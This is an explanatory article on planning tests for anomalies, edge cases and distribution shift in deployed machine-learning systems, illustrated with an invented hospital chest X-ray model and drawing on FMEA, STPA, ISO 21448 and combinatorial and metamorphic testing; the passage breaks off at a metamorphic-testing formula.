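# Test plans for detecting anomalies and edge-case failures in deployed machine-learning systems

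## Anomalies, edge cases and test plans

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples, which might be X-rays with their diagnoses, many hours of driving, or a large body of text. Developers then score the model on examples they held back, but the score measures only how well it does on examples like those. Models used in hospitals, on roads and in chatbots also receive other kinds of input, and a model with an excellent score can fail badly on them. A test plan for anomalies and edge cases is a written plan for finding such failures, mostly before release, with monitoring afterwards to catch some of the rest.

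In a hypothetical hospital network, a chest X-ray screening model processes 10,000 images a day and gets 500 of them wrong, an error rate of 5%. The model was designed for adults, but 10 of the daily images are children's X-rays. If the model got all ten wrong, they would make up 2% of the day's errors. Getting all ten right instead would lower the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A test set of 1,000 images drawn at random from this traffic would contain one child's X-ray on average, so the overall score would barely reflect how the model performs on children.

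### The model and the system around it

A machine-learning system includes the model, the software around it and the people who use it. In the invented hospital, software fetches the image file and converts it to the size and greyscale that the model needs. The model returns a score, and if the score crosses a threshold, the image is flagged and moved up a radiologist's worklist. Some X-ray files store the greyscale inverted, with bone dark and air bright. If the conversion software ignores this, the model receives a negative and may return nonsense, although the model itself hasn't changed. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) divide testing into work on the model alone, on the integrated system and on the system in operation. They found plenty of research on the first and much less on the other two.

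Written code is easier to check than a learned model because the tester can read the rule the programmer worked from, such as the rule for calculating a dose. Nobody can write the rule for what pneumonia looks like in pixels, which is why the hospital wanted a learned model. The hospital can still state a requirement ("find pneumonia in adults"), but the requirement does not determine the right output for a given image.

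The missing rule also weakens the standard practice of testing a few inputs in place of many. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 1* (2022), the general volume of the international software-testing standard, points out that testers can almost never try every input, even with ordinary software. So they sort inputs into equivalence partitions, classes that they expect the program to treat alike, and test one or two members of each. Testers can often check that expectation by reading written code, but they can't do this with a learned model, which can give different scores to two X-rays that a radiologist would call the same case.

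Outputs are also statistical. In hand-written code, a wrong output normally points to a defect that somebody should fix. A model that is wrong on 5% of images will produce wrong outputs in any test of reasonable size, so how often it errs and on which images matter more than any single error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues add that learned systems can return different outputs for the same input. Large language models do this because they usually pick each word partly at random. An image classifier with fixed settings normally gives the same output for the same image, so in the hospital's case the randomness comes mainly from which images arrive.

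A person or a program has to decide whether an output is wrong. Testers call whichever does this a test oracle, a term that *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces to William Howden's work of 1978. The paper defines an oracle as a partial function from a test (what the tester did and what the system did in response) to true or false, where "partial" means that some tests get no verdict. It also defines an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which is always right, and says that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A real oracle can therefore accept wrong behaviour or reject right behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong within a test budget.

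For the hospital, the obvious oracle is a radiologist. But radiologists disagree with one another, and only some patients have had the biopsy or CT scan that might settle the matter. Other oracles are easier to apply but check less. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should not change the answer, such as making an X-ray slightly brighter, and checks that the output stays the same. In differential testing, the tester runs several models on the same input and investigates every disagreement. Neither method requires the diagnosis, but a model passes the first test if it misses the tumour in both the original and brightened images, and models pass the second if they all make the same mistake.

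Anomalies make testing harder because sometimes none of the model's possible outputs is right. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) give the example of a picture of a frog shown to a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog". The model cannot be correct, but the system around it can still respond correctly by withholding the answer or calling a person. The oracle for such a test therefore has to check what the system did with the model's label.

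### Four terms for unusual cases

An anomaly is an input, output or pattern of behaviour that departs from what the system's builders expected. Software engineers also use the word more loosely. In ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, "anomaly report" is another name for an incident report, which can cover any unexpected event during a product's life.

An edge case is a rare or extreme situation in which the system may fail. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) starts from a definition by Koopman and colleagues, who describe an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. "Rare" is relative here, because the situation comes up often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. The ten children's X-rays a day easily meet that standard, since they add up to 3,650 a year. Later work by Vater and colleagues added novelty to the definition.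 For example, electric scooters were an edge case for driving systems when they first appeared, even though they soon became common.

In Vater's usage, an edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as very low visibility. A corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and a car ahead that brakes suddenly. The distinction is useful, but many authors use the terms interchangeably, so Rahmani and colleagues cover both in one survey.

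An out-of-distribution input is unlike the model's training data. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) propose defining corner cases the same way, as cases whose probability under the training data is close to zero. They separate new objects in a familiar scene (an aeroplane on the road) from familiar objects under new conditions (fog, for a model trained in clear weather). Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training data include it. They object to lists of examples because people fill them with what seems strange to people. One earlier taxonomy classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some driving systems on sale from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams.

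That is a good definition of unfamiliarity, but a model does not necessarily handle every familiar input correctly. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct, and this scope only partly overlaps the training distribution. When they brightened the images in a standard image-recognition test in three steps, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the images already differ from the training data, but the model still classifies four in five correctly. There is no obvious point at which to start calling the images out-of-distribution. The model also misclassifies some unaltered images that are as ordinary as any in the training set.

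The same distinction applies to X-rays. A model may correctly report clear lungs even if a necklace left on during the scan makes the image unusual. It may also miss a small tumour behind the heart in an ordinary-looking image. Rahmani and colleagues give similar examples from driving. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly but not an edge case, while high speed, poor visibility and a sharp bend can make ordinary data an edge case.

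Suppose a component in the invented hospital flagged all ten children's images every day and nothing else. It would detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly but miss at least 490 of the day's 500 errors. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), many real components of this kind instead measure whether an input produces atypical values inside the model or an unconfident prediction, which is different from whether the input came from the training distribution.

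### Distribution shift

All four terms can apply to a single case, whereas distribution shift is a property of many cases together. It occurs when the data in use differ from the data in training or testing. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* attributes it, in medicine, to the passage of time and to moves between settings. Either can change the patients, disease rates, workflows and testing protocols.

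Here x is an image, y is the correct answer, and P is how often something occurs. Three kinds of shift differ in which part changes.

- **The inputs change (covariate shift).** P(x) changes while P(y given x) stays the same. The hospital buys new scanners that produce images with higher contrast. The patients have the same diseases as before, and a radiologist would give the same readings.
- **The frequency of the answers changes (label shift, or prevalence shift).** P(y) changes while P(x given y) stays the same. A bad winter brings in more patients with pneumonia, but pneumonia looks on an X-ray as it always did.
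- **The relation between input and answer changes (concept shift).** The same image now has a different correct answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of certain hazy patches in the lungs, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia after it.

Label shift is easy to underrate because it can leave the error rate unchanged. Suppose that the invented model misses 5% of sick patients and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, and that the share of sick patients rises from 2% to 10%. The error rate stays at 5%, but the number of sick patients missed rises from 10 to 50 a day, and the number of flags from 680 to 1,400. The share of flags that are correct rises from 28% to 68%. Label shift therefore changes the probability of disease given the image, as concept shift does, but under label shift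 each disease still looks the same.

These distinctions matter because the repairs differ. New scanners may require new image processing or training on the new images. A change in disease rates may require a new threshold, and a change in what the images mean may require new labels. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that hospitals therefore need to identify the kind of shift as well as detect it. Their method separates covariate shift, prevalence shift and mixtures of the two in chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images, but it does not cover concept shift. Statistical tests on incoming images can detect new scanners, but concept shift is the hardest kind to detect without new diagnoses because the images themselves may not change.

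A shift can also occur without a single anomalous input. During the pneumonia winter every image is ordinary, and only the count is unusual. A detector, which scores inputs or outputs one at a time, may have nothing to flag. Noticing the change takes a monitor, a process that follows the system over time. (Guérin and colleagues call their one-at-a-time components "runtime monitors", so the word needs care.)

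### What a test plan contains

*Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 2* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, 2021) defines a test plan as a detailed description of test objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them. The template in Part 3 (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3, 2021) has headings for the context of testing, assumptions, stakeholders, communication, a risk register, the test strategy, activities, staffing and schedule.

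The series covers all kinds of software. In November 2025, ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), set out how to apply it to AI. The specification uses an AI system's risks to choose the tests, and it adds test types for data quality and for models. Other parts of the 42119 series deal with red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and with systems that generate text from prompts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues hold that traditional testing is insufficient for learned systems. Their view is mostly compatible with the specification, because the paperwork and order of work from traditional testing carry over well even though the techniques and oracles need additions.

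For unusual cases, a plan needs at least the following parts. The right-hand column is invented, like the hospital.

| Part | What it settles | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which version, uses and conditions the plan covers | Adult chest images from the network's own scanners; children are outside the operating domain, the written set of conditions in which the system is meant to work |
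| Risks | What could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad | The system misses a collapsed lung, or scores a child's image as an adult's |
| Test items | The things under test | The model, the conversion software, the detector, the whole chain up to the worklist |
| Test conditions | The circumstances that tests must include | Portable scanner, inverted greyscale, a child's image |
| Oracles | Who or what judges each output | Two radiologists, with a third to settle disputes; for children, a rule that the image must go to a person |
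| Pass criteria | Which results are good enough | A maximum miss rate for each type of scanner; no child's image in the test gets an automatic reading |
| Environment | The hardware, software and data for the tests | A copy of the hospital's image server with the same conversion software |
| Responsibilities | Who does the work and who decides | A named radiologist approves the labels; a named manager, outside the development team, decides on release |

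Risks determine the test conditions. The 2021 edition of the ISO/IEC/IEEE documentation standard replaced the term "test condition" with "test model" because users had trouble understanding the old term. In a machine-learning project, however, "test condition" is less confusing because "model" already means the thing under test.

Two parts of the table need more thought here than in an ordinary software project. The standard puts expected results in each test case, which records one test's starting conditions, inputs and expected outcome. That works when expected results are easy to obtain, but when each one takes two radiologists' time, the choice of oracle belongs in the plan itself, next to the budget. Pass criteria also change. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE, a test result is a pass or fail for a single case, and a model that is wrong on 5% of images would fail about 50 cases in every thousand. The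 hospital needs a rule about rates for each slice (a subset of the data that shares a feature, such as one scanner), written down before anyone sees the results.

### Two jobs under one name

People use "anomaly-detection test plan" for two kinds of test. The first checks how the whole system handles unusual inputs. For a system designed for images of adults, testers send images of children through every stage and check where each one ends up. The second checks the component that should detect unusual inputs. Testers give this detector a mix of adults' and children's images, then count how many children's images it flags and how many adults' images it flags by mistake.

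Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the other. If one hospital's detector flags all ten children's images but the worklist software drops the flags, the children still get an automatic reading from a model meant for adults. A second hospital's detector might miss all ten, but the children's images would still go to a radiologist if the conversion software reads each patient's age from the file and sends every child's image there. A test that scored only the detector would pass the first hospital and fail the second.

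## Choosing what to test

Testers can't try every possible input, so a plan needs a list of test conditions and a reason for each. The team usually starts from the system's purpose. It writes down the operating domain, lists the hazards, and traces each hazard to conditions that could trigger it. It then ranks the conditions by how much harm they could do and how often they occur, and gives each one an oracle and a pass criterion.

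One entry for the invented X-ray model might cover the hazard that it scores a child's image as an adult's. The model is meant to move urgent images of adults up the radiologist's worklist, so children are outside its operating domain. The hazard could occur whenever a child has an X-ray, and an age check would not help if the file had no date of birth. Ten such images arrive a day, and a child with a collapsed lung could die waiting, so the entry ranks high. The oracle and pass criterion given earlier apply here, so every child's image in the test must go to a person without a score.

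### Writing down the operating domain

For a dose calculator, the operating domain could be a few ranges of numbers. The domain is harder to define for images, and developers commonly describe the training data instead, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) write in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*. A team can also describe the domain in terms that people and software can check.

The invented hospital's description might cover patients aged 18 or over, frontal chest images, the network's own fixed and portable scanners, and greyscale stored with either black or white as the lowest value. It would also say that the score only sets the order of the worklist and that a radiologist reads every image. Each limit leads to tests on both sides. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 lecture in Carnegie Mellon University's course Machine Learning in Production, repeats the old advice from software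 testing that errors often occur at boundaries. For age, that means testing patients aged 17 and 18. Their lungs look much the same, so this pair tests the age calculation more than the model.

The restriction to frontal images is realistic because, according to *Navigating the Spectrum*, most chest X-ray tools use only the frontal image, whereas radiologists also look at the side view. The plan therefore needs side views, to check that the software rejects them. It also needs frontal images of tumours that are easier to see from the side, because those patients are within the software's domain.

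Developers can find more conditions to test by comparing the domain with the training data. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* describes a system whose F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.653 when it moved to a hospital in Vietnam. (F1 combines the share of abnormal images that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Abnormal images made up 48.4% of the training data but 27.9% of the hospital's test set. This difference alone could explain about half of the fall, since the F1 score of a system that is right on 83.5% of both abnormal and normal images would drop from 0.83 to 0.74. Many of the missed cases had rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples. Developers can count such labels before release, and any finding that is rare in the training data but likely in use belongs on the list.

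### From hazards to triggering conditions

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) separate losses from hazards. A loss is an outcome unacceptable to the people involved, such as a patient's death from a treatable condition. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. "An urgent image waits unread for too long" is a hazard, and "the model is inaccurate" is only one possible cause of it. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components in a hazard, because naming the model makes people less likely to look for causes in the worklist software or the staffing. They suggest listing no more than seven to ten system-level hazards.

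The test plan for the X-ray system needs to cover perhaps three failures: an urgent image waits too long, the system scores an image outside its domain, or a healthy patient gets further tests or treatment. *Navigating the Spectrum* mentions that false alarms can lead to unnecessary CT scans, which expose patients to radiation, and in the worst case to a chest tube for a lung that has not collapsed.

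Testers then need something specific enough to reproduce. In road-vehicle engineering, ISO 21448 defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour, as cited in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023). *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) adds that a test scenario combines the triggering condition with an operating situation. In the hospital, the condition might be a drainage tube lying across the patient's chest, and the situation a night shift with one radiologist, when a missed flag could cause a delay of hours instead of the minutes it could cause at noon.

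### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the steps of a process. For each step, a team lists how it could fail, why, and what would follow. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply it to a hospital process in which a model marks lesions on scans and a physician decides what to do. They score every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply:

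risk priority number = occurrence × severity × lack of detectability

An occurrence score of 1 means a frequency below 0.01%, and 10 means above 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. A detectability score of 1 means staff almost always catch the failure, and 10 means they catch it at most 20% of the time. The first round of scoring ignores existing safeguards. Here is an invented first round for the X-ray system.

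| Step | Failure | Occurrence | Severity | Lack of detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Scores a child's image as an adult's | 4 | 9 | 8 | 288 |
| Model | Gives a sick adult a low score | 4 | 9 | 5 | 180 |
| Worklist | Drops a flag | 1 | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| Conversion | Ignores inverted greyscale | 2 | 9 | 3 | 54 |
| Server | Stops, leaving images in order of arrival | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

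If the hospital adds an age check that catches nearly every child's image, the detectability score in the first row falls from 8 to 2 and the product from 288 to 72. The age check then needs to be tested too.

The scores depend heavily on assumptions. Mercolli and colleagues give improper input a detectability score of only 3 because they expect the resulting output to look wrong. That may be fair for a program that draws outlines on a scan. Improper input scores 8 for the X-ray model because the model returns a single number, and a child's number looks like anyone else's.

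Multiplying the scores can also hide serious failures. In Mercolli and colleagues' table, a wrongly applied treatment has the maximum severity of 10 but a product of only 20, while improper input has a severity of 5 and a product of 30. A team that tested in order of the product would test improper input before the wrongly applied treatment, which is potentially fatal. It is safer to review every high-severity entry first and use the product to order the rest.

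### System-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen even though every part works as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs opened, sensors produced brief false signals, as engineers knew they would. Nobody had accounted for these signals in the software requirements, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

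System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, looks for such cases by treating safety as a problem of control. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

1. List the losses and hazards, and turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "no urgent image waits more than an hour".
2. Draw who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back.
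3. For each control action, look for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur.

In the X-ray system, the main control action is the flag that moves an image up the worklist. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways for a control action to be hazardous, and the flag can go wrong in all of them:

- **It is missing.** A patient with a collapsed lung joins the back of the queue.
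- **It is wrong.** Healthy patients' images move ahead of sick patients' images.
- **It comes at the wrong time.** The score arrives after the image has already waited an hour.
- **It ends too soon.** A technician adds a second view, and the software resets the priority.

The fourth step turns up a case that a part-by-part analysis could easily overlook. In the pneumonia winter described earlier, the model misses more sick patients, and those patients wait behind twice as many flagged images. No component has failed, but the constraint on waiting times may no longer hold. To test this, the hospital can replay a winter day's images through a copy of the worklist and measure how long urgent images wait when the model hasn't flagged them.

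STPA also covers unsafe human actions. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists their usual causes as poor feedback, mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves, and faulty instructions. For example, a radiologist might come to believe that an unflagged image is normal. Testers could give radiologists unflagged images with known findings and check whether they miss more than they do with flagging turned off.

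Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are its main advocates, and Hong and colleagues call it labour-intensive and dependent on scarce expertise. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes it as a worst-case method, so the frequencies for ranking must come from another source, such as traffic counts. For the hospital, FMEA is probably enough for the path from scanner to score, while the worklist and its readers justify the extra work of STPA.

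### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard for carmakers on hazards that arise without a fault. It covers functions such as emergency braking that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the car's surroundings. It excludes cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and the electronic faults that ISO 26262 covers. The standard does not apply to hospitals, but its way of sorting scenarios works well there too. The examples here are invented.

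- **Known and not hazardous:** an adult's frontal image from one of the network's scanners.
- **Known and hazardous:** an image with inverted greyscale.
- **Unknown and hazardous:** a new brand of heart-monitor patch that looks like a tumour on the image, before anyone has noticed the problem.
- **Unknown and not hazardous:** a new hospital gown whose metal snaps have no effect on the score.

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard requires engineers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios directly and change the function until that risk is acceptable. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. They can search for unknown scenarios by varying the details of scenarios, systematically or at random, and by driving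 in real traffic. Once they find a hazardous scenario, they can evaluate it as a known one and repair the function. Before release, the manufacturer must also define how it will monitor vehicles in the field.

Testers can measure the risk from scenarios that nobody has identified. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency braking system. If the system brakes for no reason, the car behind may hit the braking car. The example therefore requires unwanted braking to be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. If drivers cover M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is M/A. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, that is 3 million kilometres. Testers then drive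 and count every unwanted braking, whatever caused it, so the count includes triggers that no one had listed.

This is a good answer in principle, but showing a rate of one event per 3 million kilometres with confidence requires driving several times that distance, and the result holds only for traffic like that in the test. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the driving and found none that could fully replace it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur.

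### The ML Test Score and current practice

Hazard analysis does not show whether a team has the basic tests that any learned system needs. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google proposed 28 such tests, seven in each of four groups.

- **Data:** for example, the team has written down what values to expect and has tested the code that prepares the inputs.
- **Model:** quality is good enough on every important slice, and a simpler model would not do as well.
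- **Infrastructure:** the team tests the whole pipeline together, tries each new model on a little live traffic first, and can quickly go back to the old one.
- **Monitoring:** inputs have the same values in training and in live use, and predictions have not become worse.

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and sharing the documented results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. Each group of tests can therefore earn up to seven points, and the final score is that of the lowest group. Suppose the invented hospital earns 4 for data, 6 for the model, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring. Its final score is 1, which on the paper's scale suggests possible "serious holes in reliability". An average would give it 4 and hide the weak monitoring. With the minimum, the hospital can't raise its score by improving its model tests. Breck and colleagues chose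 the minimum because they consider all four groups important, although they concede that it gives people less credit for individual improvements.

"The ML Test Score" reports interviews with 36 Google teams and found no test that more than 80% of them had in place. One of the rarest was the check that inputs have the same values in training and live use, although mismatches had caused problems for many teams. For example, a mismatch would occur if the training software corrected inverted greyscale images and the live software did not. Teams that worked only with images or audio thought that many of the data tests did not apply to them, and the paper recommends that these teams inspect the raw data.

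All 28 tests count equally, whatever the system is for. A team also gets the point for testing slices whichever slices it chooses, so the hospital could score well without ever testing a child's X-ray. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) fills part of this gap by starting from the risks. It includes a clause on identifying risks, an annex with an example risk assessment, and measures of test coverage (how much of a chosen set of conditions the tests have exercised). It also applies the older standard on document reviews to AI systems, so a team can look for mistakes in the plan before running any tests.

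Current teaching gives more help with choosing the inputs. The Machine Learning in Production lecture recommends different pass criteria for different groups of inputs: very high accuracy on important everyday ones (such as "call mom" for a voice assistant), comparable accuracy across groups of people, and lower accuracy on hard cases. It also recommends testing individual capabilities, which a team can identify by watching experts work, such as radiologists looking for cancer. For language models, where many answers may be right, it suggests testing properties of the output. If a model is asked to write four answer options for a quiz question, a program can check that there are four and that each has fewer than 15 words. A second language model can judge whether the options are relevant, provided people have checked its judgements against their own.

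### A sample plan

These rows for the X-ray system, including the numbers, are invented. They are sorted by severity, then by how many images a year meet the condition.

| Hazard and triggering condition | Worst outcome | Images a year | Oracle | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System scores an image outside its domain: the patient is a child, or the file has no date of birth | Death | 3,650 | Rule: the image must go to a person | No such image in the test gets a score |
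| Urgent image waits too long: a winter surge doubles the flags, and the model has missed the patient | Death | 3,000 | Worklist log, for images with known findings | No urgent image waits more than an hour |
| Urgent image waits too long: collapsed lung on a portable scanner's image, with tubes across the chest | Death | 2,190 | Two radiologists, with a third for disputes | The model misses at most 5% of these patients |
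| Urgent image waits too long: inverted greyscale | Death | 730 | The same image stored normally | Both copies get the same score |
| Urgent image waits too long: the worklist software restarts and loses flags | Death | 60 | Comparison of flags sent and received | Every flag arrives within two minutes, or staff get an alert |
| Healthy patient gets further tests: a side view with a frontal label | Unnecessary CT scan | 7,300 | Rule: the software must reject the image | The software rejects at least 99% |

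Only the third row needs new diagnoses from radiologists. The inverted images need none, since any difference in output between the two copies is a failure. The winter surge and the restart, which make up a third of the rows, test the worklist more than the model, so a test of the model alone would leave them out. The plan must also state how many images each row needs, which depends on the failure rate that the test has to rule out.

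### Hazards missing from the list

People can list only the hazards they think of. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much experts leave out. Experts had already analysed software that plans radiation treatment twice, listing 68 possible failures in the first study and 290 in the second, broader one. A team of specialists then used four language models to look for more. The models produced 190 candidates, and after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones, the team had 79 that neither earlier study contained.

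Most of the 79 failures were minor, and only three scored above the high-risk threshold of 125. But the worst, in which staff skip a safety check because they assume the software has already done it, scored 360. Another group of experts might have found some of these failures without a language model, but the study had no such group for comparison. The models also ranked the failures poorly, giving the 79 an average risk score of 110, compared with 36 from the experts.

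A longer list is not necessarily more complete. Hong and colleagues used a language model to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model generated 1,159 hazards for under two dollars. They merged these into 50 and designed safeguards for three. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a fixed format for accident scenarios so that reviewers can see what is missing. This format should expose gaps in the analysis of the flag, for example, but not a control action left out of the diagram.

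Outside reviewers help most when they know the work or the users better than the developers do. Breck and colleagues interviewed a team that believed its speech system could not be biased because its inputs were only numbers. When the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed it had not considered this. Nair and colleagues showed their highest-ranked failures to two groups of users in South Africa. The users considered several unlikely in their clinics but saw a practical risk in accidentally exporting the wrong treatment plan.

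Field data can reveal hazards that neither developers nor reviewers imagined. Recorders in cars can save the moments when a driver unexpectedly takes over, which Reichenbächer and colleagues note is possible only in customers' own vehicles. The hospital could similarly record urgent findings in images that the model did not flag. It could also have a radiologist check 100 random images a day against the model's scores, without looking for any particular hazard. This sampling works well for common problems, but a condition as rare as the children's X-rays would appear in the sample only about once every ten days, and someone would still have to recognise what the failures had in common.

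Incident records cover more hospitals and more years than any one team's data, but they contain only what someone noticed and reported. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes user feedback, audits and incident reports in radiology AI as inconsistent and often too slow to catch new problems. Incident records are most useful as a source of specific conditions to test. If another hospital reports that its software lost flags during a restart, the example hospital can restart its own test server and count the flags the same afternoon.

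## Producing unusual inputs for tests

Once a condition is on the list, testers need inputs that meet it. They can find some in existing data. The hypothetical hospital's archive, for example, has plenty of children's X-rays. But it may not have an image that combines a collapsed lung, a portable scanner, tubes across the chest and inverted greyscale. Testers would have to make one by altering a real image or generating a new one.

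An artificial input is useful only if something like it could occur in deployment and the testers know what the system should do with it. Both conditions are harder to meet the more an input is altered. The model is more likely to give a wrong answer for a heavily altered image, but the alteration may also have changed the right answer.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
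| Boundary values | A written limit, or a point where the model's answer changes | Inputs on either side of it | The rule that sets the limit, or a known label |
| Combinations of factors | Factors and their possible settings | A short list of combinations | None; each test needs its own |
| Metamorphic relations | Existing inputs, with or without labels | Pairs of related inputs | The expected relation between the two outputs |
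| CheckList | Sentence patterns, word lists and existing texts | Many short texts | The pattern's label, or an expected relation |
| Corruption | Labelled images | Noisy, blurred or darkened copies | The original label |
| Generative models | Training images or a written prompt | New images or texts | The intended label, once a person has confirmed it |
| Search in simulation | A scenario with adjustable settings | Settings that make the system fail | A measurable rule, such as a minimum distance |

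### Boundary values

Testing on both sides of a written limit, as with the patients' ages earlier, also works for numbers that pass between components. Suppose the model should flag every image that scores 0.50 or more, but the worklist software rounds scores to one decimal place first. An image that scores 0.49 counts as 0.5 and moves up the queue by mistake. Testing 0.49 and 0.50 exposes the fault, while 0.2 and 0.8 would both give the right result.

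A learned model also has boundaries that nobody wrote down, where a small change in the input changes the answer. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares five programs that generate test images. One of them, DeepJanus, searches for these boundaries by converting a handwritten digit into curves, moving the points that control the curves, and turning the curves back into pixels. The hospital could run a simpler test by brightening an image of a known collapsed lung in small steps until the model stops flagging it, then comparing that brightness with the range its scanners produce. If no scanner produces images near that brightness, the failure matters much less.

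### Combinations of factors

Some failures occur only when two or more conditions are present at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. Suppose the hospital wants to vary five factors, each with four settings: the scanner, the patient's position, the exposure, the object on the chest (nothing, a tube, a pacemaker or a necklace) and the file format. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Instead of testing them all, testers can choose a small set, called a covering array of strength two, in which every pair of settings from different factors appears at least once.

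Sixteen tests are enough. In the table below, each row is a scanner and each column is a patient position. The three digits in each cell are the settings for exposure, object and file format, in that order.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scanner 1** | 111 | 234 | 342 | 423 |
| **Scanner 2** | 222 | 143 | 431 | 314 |
| **Scanner 3** | 333 | 412 | 124 | 241 |
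| **Scanner 4** | 444 | 321 | 213 | 132 |

For example, exposure 3 and file format 1 occur together only in the test with scanner 4 and position 2. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five factors, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, for a total of 160 pairs. Each test contains 10 pairs, so 16 tests can cover all 160 only if no pair repeats, as is the case here. Fewer than 16 tests could not cover every pair, because scanner and position alone have 16 pairs and each test covers only one of them.

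The same tests cover only a quarter of the triples. There are 10 ways to choose three factors and 4³ = 64 combinations of settings for each choice, which makes 640 triples. Each of the 16 tests contains 10 triples, so together they cover 160. Covering every triple takes 64 tests, and covering every set of four settings takes 256. *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (Grömping, 2026) describes the constructions behind these numbers, which date from 1938 and 1952. They give the smallest possible sets of tests here because there are five factors with four settings each. For most other cases, according to NIST, the US standards institute, nobody knows the smallest possible set.

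The argument for stopping at pairs or triples comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of failures. Those were mostly faults that appear every time a particular combination occurs. A learned model may fail on only some of the images with a given combination. If a pacemaker and a high exposure together raise its error rate to 30%, it will still get a single image with both right 70% of the time. The hospital therefore needs many images for each of the 16 tests, and the array specifies only which kinds to collect.

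*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers must divide a continuous factor, such as exposure, into ranges. A failure at one extreme of a range can then escape the test. The 2019 driving work deals with this by using a covering array for factors with distinct settings and a search for the continuous ones. The array also needs adjusting if some combinations are impossible, such as a standing patient and a scanner that staff use only at the bedside.

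### Metamorphic relations

A covering array still leaves the tester to find the right answer for each image. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing two outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the expected relation as an implication:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

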